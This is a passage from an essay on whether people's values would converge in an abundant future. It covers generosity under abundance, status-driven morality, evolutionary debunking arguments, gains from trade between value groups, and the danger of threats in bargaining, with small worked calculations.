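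This is a strong argument against expecting complete agreement, but Moorhouse and MacAskill need near-complete agreement only because they assume that a future must meet a very exact specification to be nearly as good as possible. People could disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that everyone should have a secure income and that nobody should have to take a job or use a drug, which is almost all Ruth and her brother would need to agree on to live in the same town.

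### Would abundance make people more generous?

There is a simple argument that it would. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, while the thousandth stranger she helps needs help as much as the first did. Suppose that a person spends c on herself and g on others, and that her utility is

ln c + 0.001g.

She spends on herself until another pound is worth no more to her spent than given away. This happens when her spending on herself, c, satisfies 1/c = 0.001, so c = 1,000. She therefore gives nothing if her income is 1,000, but if it rises to a million she gives away 999,000, or 99.9%, although she cares no more about others than before.

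Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the logic but point out that the calculation would be the same if g stood for the number of galaxies she owns, or of shrines to herself, rather than for helping others. Abundance gives more weight to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, and these may be selfish, fanatical or, like the desire for positional goods, impossible for everyone to satisfy at once. Patient people, including patient fanatics, may also come to own more because they save more.

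Present evidence gives little support to the argument that satisfying people's own needs is enough to make them generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some may plan to give more when they die, and some may want to keep the influence that a billion dollars still buys. But if the argument were right, we would expect billionaires to give more.

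### Morality and status

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts that most people want to reflect on their moral views. In his view, hopes for agreement come from a small minority who suspect that they may be wrong about morality and would like to find out. He thinks most people get their moral views from status games, in which they win respect by showing devotion to whatever their group values. An AI that faithfully served such people might help them play the same games with far more power. Dai says that part of him is more afraid of many futures in which AI does what people want than of one in which it wipes out life.

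One reply is that philosophers play status games too, but in groups that admire good arguments. This makes philosophers look less special, but it also suggests that wanting status needn't prevent reflection. A group could encourage reflection by respecting members who change their minds, though it could just as easily respect those who refuse to.

*A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) suggests instead that people condemn wrongdoing because it helps bystanders to a quarrel all take the same side and so avoid a damaging fight. Bystanders could also do this by always siding with whoever has the higher status, but that person could then exploit everyone else. If so, morality partly protects people from those with high status. But a false belief that everybody shares would coordinate bystanders as well as a true one, so this theory gives no more reason than Dai's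 to expect people to converge on the truth.

We could learn something about Dai's theory by asking what people would think if nobody could ever find out. If Ruth stopped disapproving of idle people once her opinion was private, her disapproval was probably for show. But many people have held a view for so long that they would keep it in private, even if they first adopted it to impress their friends.

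### Can people trust values that evolved?

Learning where a value came from might also change people's minds about it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, use the example of a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

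Philosophers have used some of these arguments against particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for revenge and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the arguments don't undermine universal benevolence. If everyone accepted their reasoning, people would be more likely to agree. Other arguments apply to all moral values. If these succeeded, reflection would have nothing to start from, because even deciding to keep whichever values seem most reliable depends on a value.

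Dale and Saad show how the arguments could affect a procedure like CEV, without claiming that the arguments succeed. People might drop some of their wishes after hearing the arguments. They might also change their minds about whose wishes should count, for instance if they concluded that we ignore digital minds only because our ancestors had no reason to cooperate with any. An AI could take this reasoning too far. It might learn to distrust favouritism towards one's own species and then decide that friends and family don't matter either.

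The pill analogy fits beliefs better than wants. If you learned that a pill had given you a taste for coffee, you would probably keep drinking coffee. Owen might accept that his love of winning evolved and still enter the next tournament, while someone already ashamed of her rivalry might find the same explanation a relief. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using evolution to define what humans value and to explain when they are likely to be mistaken. On that approach, the evolutionary origin of the desire for rank would be evidence that it is a real human value rather than a reason to discard it.

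### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree can still make a deal. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade, among people at least some of whom have good values, is a more likely route to an excellent future than general agreement. AI could help by finding possible deals and making contracts that nobody can break. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines environmentalists keeping the Earth while people who want to spread joy as widely as possible settle distant galaxies.

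Suppose two groups each own half of all resources. The gardeners want to live quietly and grow their own food, and 1% of the total is enough for that. The hedonists want as much pleasure in the universe as possible, so twice the resources are twice as good for them. If the gardeners give the hedonists 49% of the total, the hedonists go from 50% to 99%. The gardeners had almost no use for that 49%, so they would gain from the deal even if they got only something small in return, such as a promise to leave the night sky as it is.

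The gain from trade disappears if we replace the gardeners with strivers, who want as many lives of hard-won achievement as possible, and assume that such lives can't also be blissful. Each group values its last 1% as much as its first, so the giver in any transfer loses as much as the receiver gains.

The two groups could still do better than an equal split if some kind of life partly satisfied both. Suppose a life of cheerful striving, perhaps like those Pearce imagines, was 80% as good as the ideal by each group's standards. If they devoted everything to such lives, each group would get 80% of what it could have had with all the resources, instead of 50%. A compromise like this beats an equal split whenever it is more than half as good as the ideal by both standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that one would often exist, because each view's best use of resources may be very specific.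 Groups that seem similar may even have less to trade. For example, two religions that want to fill the world with worship of different gods may find it harder to compromise with each other than with environmentalists.

So a lot depends on how many people are like the gardeners. Much of what people asked for in Anthropic's interviews, such as time with family and financial independence, doesn't require a galaxy's resources. But they were describing what they lacked, and once they had it, they might want things that are harder to provide.

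### Threats

Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. If the strivers didn't mind suffering and knew that the hedonists hated it, they could threaten to create a lot of it unless the hedonists gave them resources. Suffering might take far fewer resources to produce than happiness. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as the good done by a unit spent on happiness. Even if the other 99% went into happiness, there would be 100 units of harm against 99 of good, and the hedonists would have preferred an empty universe.

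A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 describes a related problem, which Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. One way to combine people's wishes is to let them bargain, on the understanding that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would really like to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. Even if the other 99% all want the same future, the value they can expect if bargaining fails is

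0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to bargain on those terms.

A law against threats wouldn't stop people like this, because they would create the hell even if nobody could pay them not to. A society would have to ban the hell itself. But a majority with the power to do that could also ban things it merely found distasteful, which might include what a minority valued most. MacAskill notes that most rich countries already ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best things money can buy.
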